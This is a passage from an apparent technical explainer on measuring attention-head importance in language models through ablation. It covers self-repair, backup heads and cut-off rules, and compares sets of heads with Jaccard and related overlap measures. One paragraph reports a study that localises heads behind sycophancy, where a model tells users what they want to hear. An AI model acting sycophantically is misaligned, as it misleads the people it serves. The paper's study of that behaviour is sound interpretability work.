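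A circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays did well under mean ablation, but its accuracy fell to zero under resampling. With mean ablation, the model can get about 33% by chance even without a working circuit. Resampling inserts an output from another athlete's prompt, which can push the model towards a specific wrong sport. The researchers who found the circuit were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every component involved, so the zero accuracy does not refute their account.

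Small transformers compiled from known programs offered a cleaner test, because researchers know in advance which connections the program needs. Researchers had originally defined the correct circuits by zero ablation but searched for them with resampling, which leaves intact any information common to all the prompts, and the search methods seemed to perform badly. When the re-tests used resampling for both steps and compared connections with connections, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. Similarly, if one study zero-ablates heads on task A and another resamples them on task B, some of the difference between their sets of heads may come from the different replacements rather than the tasks.

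The original indirect-object circuit also looked better when Li and Janson changed the ablation method. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, their search found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss than the one Wang and colleagues had built by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the hand-built one. Most of the hand-built circuit's apparent shortfall therefore seems to have come from the values inserted elsewhere in the model, not from missing components.

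### When zero and mean ablation disagree about heads

An informal 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B found sharp disagreement over individual heads. It ablated heads in layer 12 and measured how strongly a single feature responded, rather than a task score. The feature responded to the second occurrence of a word and came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a small number of active features.

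| Head in layer 12 | Change under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 appears to be the main source of the feature. Under mean ablation, removing any of these heads fails to lower the feature, and the largest change comes from head 2, which had almost no effect under zero ablation. One explanation is that a zero from head 3 disrupted later computation. But the means came from the same prompts, all of which repeated a token. If head 3 signals repetition on every prompt, some of that signal would remain in its average, and mean ablation would understate its role. Using means from prompts without repetition would help distinguish these explanations. The result covers one layer of one model, and in the same experiment, ablating head 6 lowered another feature by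 about 30% under both methods.

The reasoning-model pilot by Park and colleagues had the opposite problem, since mean-ablating the reasoning heads did about as much damage as mean-ablating the earlier circuit's heads. In the paper's main tests, zero ablation lowered the score on the same benchmark from 66.2 to 59.0 for the reasoning heads and to 53.0 for the earlier heads. These results don't allow an exact comparison of the two methods, because the pilot started from a lower score and the groups in the main tests had roughly five to ten heads.

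More separation between groups does not make zero ablation more accurate. In a larger model, Park and colleagues found that zero-ablating either group raised the score on another mathematics competition from 40.0 to 53.3. That competition has 30 problems, so the rise is equivalent to four more correct answers. The ablated heads may have been interfering with the model's reasoning, or the rise may be noise from a small test.

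### When they agree

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports more reassuring results for five heads of Llama-3.1-8B, where the two methods also agree beyond school mathematics. Arithmetic performance dropped by 60.2 with zeros and 55.4 with means, while general performance fell by 1.0 with either. Because the heads were chosen beforehand, the methods' agreement about the group's effect doesn't show that they would have selected the same five.

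Li and Subramani made the largest comparison, repeating their tests on five models and six tasks with mean ablation. Across 180 combinations of model, tested task and ablated circuit, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. Their main finding, that ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task little more than ablating another task's circuit, held under both methods. With one of their two ways of finding circuits, this difference in accuracy drop was 0.7 percentage points under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean ablation.

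A correlation of 0.97 is strong evidence that this conclusion does not depend on the choice between zeros and means, but much weaker evidence that rankings of heads don't depend on it. Each of the 180 results comes from ablating a whole circuit, including MLP blocks, and in the Gemma models one method's circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Li and Subramani also selected the circuits before this test and kept them fixed, so the choice of replacement could change how much damage removing a circuit did, but not which components were in it.

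Zero and mean ablation can select different sets of heads even when their single-head scores are very highly correlated. Suppose six heads score 10, 3.0, 2.8, 2.6, 0 and 0 under zero ablation, and 10, 2.5, 2.7, 2.9, 0 and 0 under mean ablation. The correlation is above 0.99, mostly because the first head and the last two score the same under both methods. But the top three are heads 1, 2 and 3 under zero ablation and heads 1, 3 and 4 under mean ablation. The two sets share two of four heads, so their Jaccard index is 0.5, even though the model and task are the same.

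## When does removing one head at a time give the wrong ranking?

When a researcher ablates one head, the others still work, and one of them may supply the missing signal. The score then understates what the ablated head normally contributes. If the model needs several heads together to succeed, the score overstates each head's contribution, because ablating any one of them loses the whole result.

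### Two heads that send the same signal

Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 3 logits, and two heads write identical signals that indicate which answer is right. A later layer uses whichever signal is larger. If a researcher mean-ablates only head 1, the later layer uses head 2's signal and the lead stays at 3. Ablating only head 2 also leaves the lead at 3. Both heads therefore score zero and are left out of the important-head set, even though ablating them together removes the whole lead.

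| What the later layer does | Score, head 1 | Score, head 2 | Loss from ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the larger of two equal signals | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Multiplies two different signals | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adds two equal signals | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

As in the earlier two-head model, multiplying the heads' contributions makes both heads necessary, so their individual scores add up to twice the loss from removing both. They add up to exactly that loss only in the additive case.

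The two copies needn't be equally strong. If head 2's signal is half the size of head 1's, ablating head 1 reduces performance by 1.5 and ablating head 2 has no effect. Head 1 looks half as important as it is in normal operation, and head 2 looks irrelevant even though it provides all the performance that remains when head 1 is ablated.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. In their experiments, OR gates typically connected backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connected paths for different functions that the model needed together. Automated searches also struggle with OR gates. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a one-layer transformer in which two heads form an OR gate. None of the three circuit-finding methods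 tested on it identified both heads.

When one head backs up another, ablating both causes a larger loss than the sum of their single-head losses, but some papers use "redundancy" for the opposite pattern. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) zero-ablates pairs of heads in a physics classifier and describes one pair as strongly redundant because the single-head losses added up to 2.24 but the joint loss was only 0.73. At least one of those heads must have caused a loss of 1.12 or more by itself, so ablating its partner as well undid some of the damage, which is hard to explain by one head standing in for the other.

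### Backup heads in real models

The best-known backups are in the indirect-object circuit. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started writing the right name. The eight with the most direct influence on the logits after the ablation are called backup heads. Before the ablation, four of them behaved much like mover heads, two attended to both names equally and copied them, and two mostly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

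Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the handover more closely in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, where they ablated heads by zeroing their contributions. When they ablated the mover heads, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response compensated for part of the loss. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

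This happens in larger models too. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete plays. The researchers resample-ablated whole attention layers, using outputs from 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer. In one example, ablating layer 18 increased layer 20's contribution. For ablations in the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a whole layer is a much larger intervention than ablating a single head, so this percentage doesn't transfer directly to head scores.

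In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) resample-ablated each head in Pythia-1B individually, using a million tokens of ordinary text rather than a narrow task. They compared the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the actual change in that logit after ablation. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some repair, but it was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

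Rushing and Nanda think that partial repair often leaves the list of important heads intact, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that one can lose a large fraction of its score and still stand out. They expect more trouble with borderline heads, especially if some are repaired much more than others. This is a reasonable defence of using ablation to find the core of one circuit. It is a weaker defence of comparing circuits with a Jaccard index, which counts a borderline head as much as the most important one.

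Repair also seems to depend on what a head does. Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of it in induction heads, though they describe this as anecdotal. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a result consistent with this from mean-ablating five strong induction heads, a larger group containing them, and the rest of that group. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effect of ablating them plus the effect of ablating the rest was well over the effect of ablating the whole group. If the two parts backed each other up, the sum would be smaller than the whole group's effect.

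*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found that, on two small algorithmic tasks, ablating a set of seemingly unimportant components together did 14 times as much damage as predicted from ablating each one alone.

### Where the repair comes from

Some repair needs no backup head at all. Before a transformer converts the final residual stream into logits, layer normalisation divides it by a measure of its size. Removing a head's contribution often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left counts for more. If $S$ is the divisor before ablation and $S'$ the divisor afterwards, and no other component changes its output, Rushing and Nanda show that

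$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE ,$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% rescaling has hidden almost two-fifths of the head's effect.

The same formula applies to the logit difference, but rescaling usually hides less of a head's effect there because the logit difference is usually smaller than a single large logit. If the logit difference is 3.56 and the head contributes 0.5 to it, removing the head changes it by 0.07 − 0.51 = −0.44, so rescaling hides only about an eighth of the head's contribution.

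Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, on the tokens where a head had its largest direct effects, rescaling made up for about 30% of that effect on average. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Researchers can remove this source of repair by reusing the divisors from the normal run.

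Repair can also come from components that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit, and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In GPT-2 small, the two heads that lower the logits of names (10.7 and 11.10) behave this way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes to them 39% of the self-repair that occurs when the mover heads are ablated. McGrath and colleagues saw the same pattern in late MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced some of it to small sets of neurons that differed from prompt to prompt.

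The remaining cause is backup, where another head takes over the removed head's job. Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 learned this because its training included dropout. McGrath and colleagues found that a model trained without dropout also compensated for ablations, so dropout can't be necessary, although it may have contributed in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it signals that the job is done. Without that signal, a later head does it. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the mover heads normally read, the backup heads began copying names. The backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, so "backup" is a better description of their role on this task than of the heads in general.

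A head that takes over an ablated head's function arguably belongs in a full account of how the model can do the task, but rescaling is a side effect of the ablation and gives no reason to add a head to the circuit.

### How backups change an overlap

Suppose two tasks both use heads 1, 2 and 3, and removing any one of them would lower the logit difference by 2 if nothing compensated. On task A nothing does, but on task B a later head makes up for 70% of head 3's effect, so head 3 scores only 0.6. With a threshold of 1, the sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2}, and the Jaccard index is 0.67 instead of 1. If the researcher keeps the top three heads instead, an unrelated head 4 that scores 0.8 on task B replaces head 3 in that task's set. The index then falls to 0.5, even though both tasks use the same three heads and differ only in whether head 3 has a backup.

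Self-repair can also raise the overlap. Suppose two tasks share heads 1 and 2, but task A also uses head 5 and task B also uses head 6. The true Jaccard index is 0.5. If backup heads compensate when head 5 or head 6 is ablated, both measured sets are {1, 2} and the index is 1. This could happen if early heads that many tasks share have no backups while the heads that write the answer do.

It is unclear how often backups differ between tasks. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the same later heads compensate in different contexts. Gong and colleagues found that the response depends on which heads are removed. Removing other sets of three heads, matched to the mover heads for damage and depth, did not expose the known backups. A backup that depends on which heads are removed could well be active on one task and not another.

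Removing one head at a time can sometimes reveal a shared head even when it has backups. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines three kinds of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It identifies three heads as substitutes for one another, but two of them still had the largest effects in their layer under single-head zero ablation, and those two mattered across the different kinds of sycophancy.

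### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to ablate heads in groups. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so testing every pair takes about 70 times as many ablation runs as testing single heads. Testing pairs would probably still miss the indirect-object backups, since removing all three mover heads barely affected the task. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) takes ten heads from this task and mean-ablates every subset of them, 1,024 in total. Doing the same for all 26 heads in the circuit would require about 67 million subsets.

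Researchers therefore have to choose which groups to test, and the choice affects what they find. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model to check whether the two responded alike. The results for random subsets and whole classes of heads suggested that the circuit was complete. But a greedy search, which built up subsets one component at a time, found some whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

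Large groups also need controls. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ablated 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B, which destroyed 97.1% of the effect under study. Ablating a control group matched by layer destroyed 90.5%, but 222 of its heads were also in the original group because some layers had too few other heads to choose from.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to remove the heads already known to matter and score the rest again. Gong and colleagues rank each remaining head by how much its effect grows after the removal. This takes two ablation runs per head plus two shared runs, or 284 for the 141 heads left in GPT-2 small. They measured success as the probability that a known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance. Ordinary single-head ablation scored 0.60 and their method scored 0.94. Reusing the normal run's layer-normalisation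 divisors raised their method's score to 0.98.

That test somewhat favoured the method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the same three heads. Across a wider set of mechanisms, the new scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the agreement was weak, with an average rank agreement of 0.12. The method also needs a good initial set of heads to remove. In the case of two equal signals, single-head ablation finds neither head, so it can't supply that set.

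Greedy removal doesn't need an initial set. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes a version that removes the head with the smallest effect, rescores the rest, and repeats. When two heads carry equal signals, both score zero at first, and the procedure removes one. The other then scores 3 and stays. Continuing until no heads remain takes 10,440 ablation runs in GPT-2 small.

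This works well for finding a small set of heads that can do the task, but it makes comparisons between tasks unreliable because noise may determine which of two equal heads is removed first. If the procedure keeps head 1 on one task and head 2 on the other, the overlap between the two sets is zero, even though the model handles both tasks the same way.

Another approach is to start with every head ablated and restore one at a time. When two heads carry equal signals, restoring either one brings back the full lead of 3, so both score 3. When the model needs both heads, restoring only one brings back none of the lead, so both score 0. Chen and colleagues recommend combining this with ordinary ablation, because each method detects heads that the other misses. Using both roughly doubles the number of runs. In a real model, though, a restored head may do nothing because the earlier heads that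 supply its input are still ablated.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a head's effect over many such states. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) defines a head's value as

$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{A \in P}\bigl[V(A \cup h) - V(A)\bigr],$$

where $P$ covers the orders in which the heads could be switched on, $A$ is the set already on when head $h$'s turn comes, and $V$ is the improvement over having every head off. With two equal signals, whichever head comes first adds 3 and the second adds 0, so each averages 1.5. When the model needs both, the first adds 0 and the second adds 3, and each again averages 1.5.

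Shapley values always add up to the total, and neither head disappears from the ranking. But all three arrangements in the table get the same pair of scores, so the values can't distinguish a backup from a necessary partner. They also count a head's effect when most of the model is off, and the model's behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Computing exact values requires testing every subset of heads, so researchers approximate them. Sampling 100 random orders in GPT-2 small would take about 14,400 runs per task. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses such approximations to score heads on a range of grammatical phenomena.

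Measuring direct effects takes much less compute, because one normal run shows how much each head contributes directly to the answer. Nothing has been removed, so later components have no damage to repair. However, this method misses inactive backups and heads that work through other heads, including the inhibition heads. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) add that projecting an earlier layer's output straight onto the logits can mislead, because representations change between the middle and the end of the model. Direct effects are most useful alongside ablation scores. A head with a large direct effect and a small ablation score is a good candidate for a second test, with the layer-normalisation divisors frozen and the likely backups removed.

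## How do head scores become sets, and how is their overlap calculated?

Ablation gives each head a score, but the Jaccard index compares two sets of heads. The researcher has to choose a cut-off for each set, and different cut-offs can produce very different overlaps from the same scores.

### Where to cut the ranking

Suppose a model has 20 heads, and their scores add up to 5.0 on each of two tasks. Task A depends mostly on two heads, and its nonzero scores are 3.0, 1.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. Task B depends on many heads, and its nonzero scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1. Every score has a standard error of 0.08.

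| Rule | Heads kept, task A | Heads kept, task B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 4 heads | 4 | 4 |
| Top 20% of heads | 4 | 4 |
| Score of at least 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Fewest heads that hold 80% of the total | 2 | 7 |
| Score more than two standard errors above zero | 3 | 9 |

Keeping a fixed number of heads gives both tasks sets of the same size, which makes the overlap easy to interpret. But the last two heads kept for task A together account for only 7% of its total score, while the heads left out for task B account for 40% of its total. The Jaccard index then counts task A's two minor heads as much as the two that the task depends on.

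Keeping a fixed percentage of heads is equivalent to keeping a fixed number within one model, but not across models of different sizes. Merullo and colleagues compared the top ten heads for the indirect-object and coloured-objects tasks, ranked by path patching. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Ten heads are 1.4% of the 720 in GPT-2 Large but 0.8% of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. Keeping 1.4% in both models would have extended the GPT-2 XL lists to about 17 heads each, and those lists might have overlapped.

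A threshold on the score allows the set to grow with the number of heads that matter, but the result depends on the metric's scale. If the logit difference is 6 on one task and 1 on another, a head whose ablation halves both differences gets scores of 3 and 0.5, so a threshold of 1 keeps it only for the first task. Dividing each score by the task's original logit difference fixes this.

Keeping a share of the total effect also avoids the problem of scale. However, it treats single-head scores as portions of a whole, which they aren't when heads back each other up or need each other. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, use a rule that tests the components together. They take circuits of different sizes from the top of a ranking, ablate everything else, and choose the smallest one whose loss stays within a budget $\tau$:

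$$k^* = \min\{k : L(C_k) \le \tau\}.$$

Here $C_k$ contains the top $k$ components, and $L(C_k)$ is the loss when only those components remain active. Raising the budget from 0.04 to 0.20 reduced the average circuit from 36% of the components to 24%. These components are much smaller than heads, and an optimisation procedure ranks them, but researchers could apply the same rule to a list of ablated heads. They would also have to decide what to do when no circuit meets the budget, since only 30% of the searches found one that met the strictest budget.

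A significance test removes heads whose scores could easily be noise. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* marks heads that reach the two-sigma level across five models trained with different random seeds. In a study of one pretrained model, the variation would have to come from the prompts, so whether a head passes would depend on the number of prompts. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts. The score is 0.6 standard errors above zero with 200 prompts, but 4 with 10,000. The same tiny effect passes the two-sigma threshold only in the larger study. Significance therefore works better as a second condition on heads that already have a large enough effect.

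Li and Subramani take the top K% of components on each prompt separately, then usually keep those that appear in at least half of the prompts' lists. Unlike averaging the scores first, this can exclude a component that matters greatly on a few prompts, even if its average score is high. The size of the set also depends on how much the prompts' lists overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, each addition prompt had 70 components in its top 10%, but the addition circuit had about 57.

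### Signed or absolute scores

Ranking by signed score puts the heads that help the model at the top. Ranking by absolute score also puts harmful heads there, such as the two in GPT-2 small that lower the logits of names. With absolute scores, a head that raises the logit difference by 1 on one task and lowers it by 1 on another counts as shared, even though it helps with only one of them. Signed ranking is the better default for testing whether two tasks need the same heads, and a researcher can compare the harmful heads separately.

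Sheng and Fu ranked individual weights by the absolute size of their estimated effect, which mixes positive and negative effects, and set the top 10,000 to zero. In 16 of 18 cases, this raised the loss more than zeroing random weights did. In the other two, it lowered the loss, probably because the selected weights had opposing effects.

*CASS* (2026) ranks heads by how far their contribution to a task exceeds their average contribution, then keeps the 20% with the largest positive values. The sets overlap little for many pairs of tasks and moderately for coding and mathematics. Some of this low overlap comes from the scoring, because subtracting the average removes heads that matter equally on every task, so the tasks could still depend heavily on the same general-purpose heads.

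### The Jaccard index

For two sets of heads $A$ and $B$, the Jaccard index is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

It is 0 when the sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. If each set has $k$ heads and they share $m$, there are $2k-m$ different heads in total, so

$$J = \frac{m}{2k-m}.$$

If two sets have ten heads each, sharing five gives a Jaccard index of 5/15, or 0.33, and sharing eight gives 8/12, or 0.67. The index is lower than the fraction of each set that is shared, unless the sets are identical or have nothing in common. Each additional shared head raises the index by more than the one before, from 0.05 for the first to 0.18 for the tenth.

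Papers that report only the number of shared heads can still be compared on this scale. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) ablated heads in four video models and compared the top 25% for its Action and Object tasks. The sets shared 34 to 57 heads, compared with 24 expected by chance. A chance overlap of 24 implies that each set had about 96 heads, so the tasks shared 35% to 59% of their important heads, with Jaccard indices from 0.22 to 0.42.

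### When one set is larger

Suppose one task has five important heads and another has 20, including all five of the first task's heads. The Jaccard index is 5/20, or 0.25. Two sets of ten that share four heads also have an index of 0.25, although neither contains the other. The overlap coefficient distinguishes these cases by dividing by the size of the smaller set:

$$O(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}.$$

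The overlap coefficient is 1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. However, a very small set can get a high coefficient by chance. A set of two heads has a 48% chance of falling entirely within 100 heads chosen at random from the 144 in GPT-2 small.

*Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) reports both the Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient for ten string-editing tasks in a small transformer. Its circuits consist of individual activations rather than whole heads. A trained mask selects these activations and replaces all others with their means. Most pairs of circuits had Jaccard indices between 0.20 and 0.30. Among the circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting it, the indices were between 0.36 and 0.42, and the overlap coefficients were around 0.60. Sets of equal size with those indices would have coefficients between 0.53 and 0.59, so the overlap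 coefficient adds little here. It is more useful for copying, because the copying circuit was the smallest and lay mostly inside the others.

One-sided recall keeps the direction of the comparison. Task A's recall is the fraction of its important heads that are also in task B's set:

$$R_{A \to B} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}.$$

In the example with five and 20 heads, recall is 1 for the smaller set and 0.25 for the larger. Recall is the right measure of what fraction of the heads needed for addition would be lost by ablating the subtraction set. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses it to compare circuits with 200 and 300 connections. Recall can reach 100% for the smaller circuit but only 67% for the larger one, since at most 200 of its 300 connections can be shared.

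The choice of what to count also affects the overlap. *The Validation Gap* (2025) calculates the Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient for connections at each token position separately. A connection therefore counts as shared only if it matters at the same position in both prompts, whereas a head can matter at different positions and still count as shared.

### Using the scores as well as the sets

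Weighted Jaccard compares the scores directly, so it needs no cut-off. If $a_h$ and $b_h$ are head $h$'s scores on the two tasks, and neither is negative, then

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_h \min(a_h,b_h)}{\sum_h \max(a_h,b_h)}.$$

Suppose each task has one head that scores 6 and two that score 1. If the tasks share only the main head, the ordinary Jaccard index of their top-three sets is 1/5, or 0.2, but the weighted index is 6/10, or 0.6. If they share only the two minor heads, the ordinary index rises to 0.5 and the weighted index falls to 2/14, or 0.14. Weighted Jaccard is better for measuring whether tasks share their most important heads.

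The scores need a common scale before the weighted index is calculated. If one task's scores are exactly half the other's, the index is 0.5 even though the pattern is identical. Dividing each task's scores by their total raises it to 1. Negative scores must be handled separately, either by setting them to zero or by comparing harmful heads on their own.

Correlation is a broader measure of whether the scores or rankings are similar across the whole model. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) used Pearson correlation, which is calculated from the scores themselves, to compare head importance in BERT across datasets. The scores came from an attribution method rather than ablation. They correlated strongly between three datasets that the paper groups as entailment detection, but a sentiment dataset had different important heads.

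Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of scores, and Kendall's tau measures how often pairs of heads have the same order in two tasks. Both count every head, including those with little effect. If ten heads in GPT-2 small have large scores and the other 134 have scores near zero, these measures mostly reflect the order of the 134. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, so a few large ones can dominate it.

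In *Beyond Head Importance*, the Spearman correlations between the Action and Object rankings were positive in all four models, agreeing with the overlap of their top sets. Reporting both measures is useful because they could have disagreed, for instance if the same few heads topped both rankings but the order of the rest was unrelated.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, combine several measures to compare types of heads rather than tasks. One measure is the average position of one type's top heads in another type's ranking. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20% for recognising which answers are possible, but about halfway down for choosing the correct answer, as randomly chosen heads would.

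An average rank can also show when heads only just miss a cut-off. If one task's top ten heads rank 11th to 20th on another task, the top-ten Jaccard index is 0. But their average rank on the second task is 15.5 out of 144, so the heads are still important on both tasks.

### Overlap as the number of heads changes

Suppose two tasks have the same ten most important heads, but the top five for one task are the bottom five of those ten for the other. The tasks share none of their next ten heads. The Jaccard index is then 0 if a researcher keeps the top five heads for each task, 1 for the top ten, and 0.33 for the top 20. All three values are correct, but none is enough by itself to describe how the tasks compare.

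It is therefore better to calculate the index for every $k$ from one head upwards and plot the results. The curve always ends at 1, because both sets eventually include every head. The early part matters most, especially before the remaining scores become too small to distinguish from noise.

Published work covers only a few cut-offs. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) defines its circuits at two, the top 2.5% and the top 5% of connections. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads rose as more of each were selected. The outputs of function-vector heads help represent the task that a prompt's examples illustrate.

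The curve doesn't always rise. Li and Subramani give the average numbers of shared and unshared components when they compare addition with their other five tasks. These counts imply the following approximate Jaccard indices:

| Share of components selected on each prompt | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

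Gemma has the lowest overlap of the three models at 5% but by far the highest at 10%. These circuits include MLP blocks as well as heads, scored with an approximation to activation patching, and this mix explains much of the jump. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, and 10% of its components is about 24. On addition prompts, nearly all of those 24 were MLP blocks. Two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.85. The other tasks' circuits include a few heads, so the actual overlap is somewhat lower. At 20%, the sets are larger than the number of MLP blocks, so they include more heads and the overlap falls. Anyone who used only the 10% cut-off could easily mistake an effect of the small number of MLP blocks for evidence about how Gemma does addition.

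Rank-biased overlap turns the curve into a single number. If $A_d$ is the fraction of heads shared by the top $d$ of each ranking, then

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{d-1}A_d ,$$

where $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value puts more weight on the first few heads. For finite rankings, the sum stops at the last rank and the result needs rescaling. Sheng and Fu used $p = 0.9$ when they extracted circuits twice from the same sparse model and compared groups of connections. The top-ten Jaccard index was about 0.8, barely above the random value of 0.75 to 0.77. Rank-biased overlap was between 0.86 and 0.88, against about 0.41 for randomly ordered rankings. The order of the groups was therefore reproducible in a way that their membership of the top ten barely revealed.

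### When heads have the same score

If several heads tie for the last places in a set, the researcher needs a rule for choosing among them. Software may take whichever heads come first in the model's numbering. This tends to favor the same low-numbered heads each time, which can create overlap without any similarity in what the heads do.

Sheng and Fu found a large effect of this kind when they compared two trained models. Both were eight-layer transformers with 1,024 heads, trained to predict the next step in short logical proofs. One was dense, while the other had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. Both models did the same task, so the results don't measure how much two tasks overlap within one model.

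For each task, Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit from each model and counted how many of its connections passed through each head. They then compared the ten heads with the highest counts. Many heads tied. When the software broke ties by head number, the average Jaccard index was 0.666 for prompts that both models solved. When it broke them at random, the index fell to about 0.028, although the circuits and counts were unchanged. For sets of ten, these values are equivalent to sharing about eight heads and about half a head, respectively. On prompts that the models narrowly failed, the index fell from 0.554 to about 0.027.

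Sheng and Fu also mean-ablated each of the 1,024 heads on nine tasks and ranked the heads by the measured change in loss. The average top-ten Jaccard index between the dense and sparse models was 0.00585, close to the 0.00534 expected from two random sets of ten. One shared head gives an index of 1/19, so an average of 0.00585 over nine tasks means the models shared one head on one task and none on the other eight. These models came from a different training seed than those in the tie experiment, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 0.666 and 0.00585 to the ranking method.

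The connection counts contained some information about which heads were important. Sheng and Fu used them to select 90 heads in each model across the nine tasks. Of these, 31 in the dense model and 46 in the sparse model ranked among the 100 most important heads for the task by mean ablation, compared with about nine expected by chance. But the counts may still be too coarse to show whether two models use the same heads.

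Low overlap between separately trained models is also less surprising than low overlap between tasks in one model. The same function can end up in differently numbered heads when models are trained separately, whereas two tasks in one model are run on the same heads. Sheng and Fu's result is therefore a reason to be careful about tie-breaking, but it can't be used to predict how much tasks will overlap.

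The same problem could arise between tasks if a researcher ranks heads by the fall in accuracy. Suppose each task has three clearly important heads, with none in common, and the same 20 other heads tie for the remaining seven places in both top tens. Breaking the ties by head number selects the same seven heads for both tasks and gives a Jaccard index of 7/13, or 0.54, whereas breaking them at random gives an average of about 0.14. Sheng and Fu recommend stating the tie-breaking rule along with the scoring method. A finer metric such as the logit difference prevents most ties, and averaging over many random choices handles the rest.

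## How much overlap would chance and noise produce?

Two unrelated tasks can share a few important heads by chance, and two sets of heads computed for the same task will rarely match exactly, because each comes from a limited sample of prompts. Interpreting a cross-task Jaccard index therefore requires knowing both the overlap between random sets and the overlap between two measurements of the same task.

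### Two random sets

Suppose task A's set of important heads contains $k$ of the model's $N$ heads, and we pick $k$ heads at random for task B. Each head we pick has a $k/N$ chance of being in task A's set, so the two sets share $k^2/N$ heads on average.

If each set holds a fraction $p$ of the heads, they share $p^2N$ on average and contain about $2pN - p^2N$ different heads between them. The Jaccard index expected by chance is then about

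$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

The Jaccard index expected by chance is 0.05 when each set holds 10% of the heads, 0.11 at 20% and 0.33 at 50%. An index of 0.33 is therefore well above chance for small sets, but no better than chance when each set holds half the heads. *Beyond Head Importance* uses the top 25% of heads, for which chance gives 0.14, so the lowest overlap implied by its results, 0.22, is only 0.08 above chance.

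An average doesn't show how often luck produces a particular overlap. The hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability that two random sets share $m$ heads:

$$P(m) = \frac{\binom{k}{m}\binom{N-k}{k-m}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

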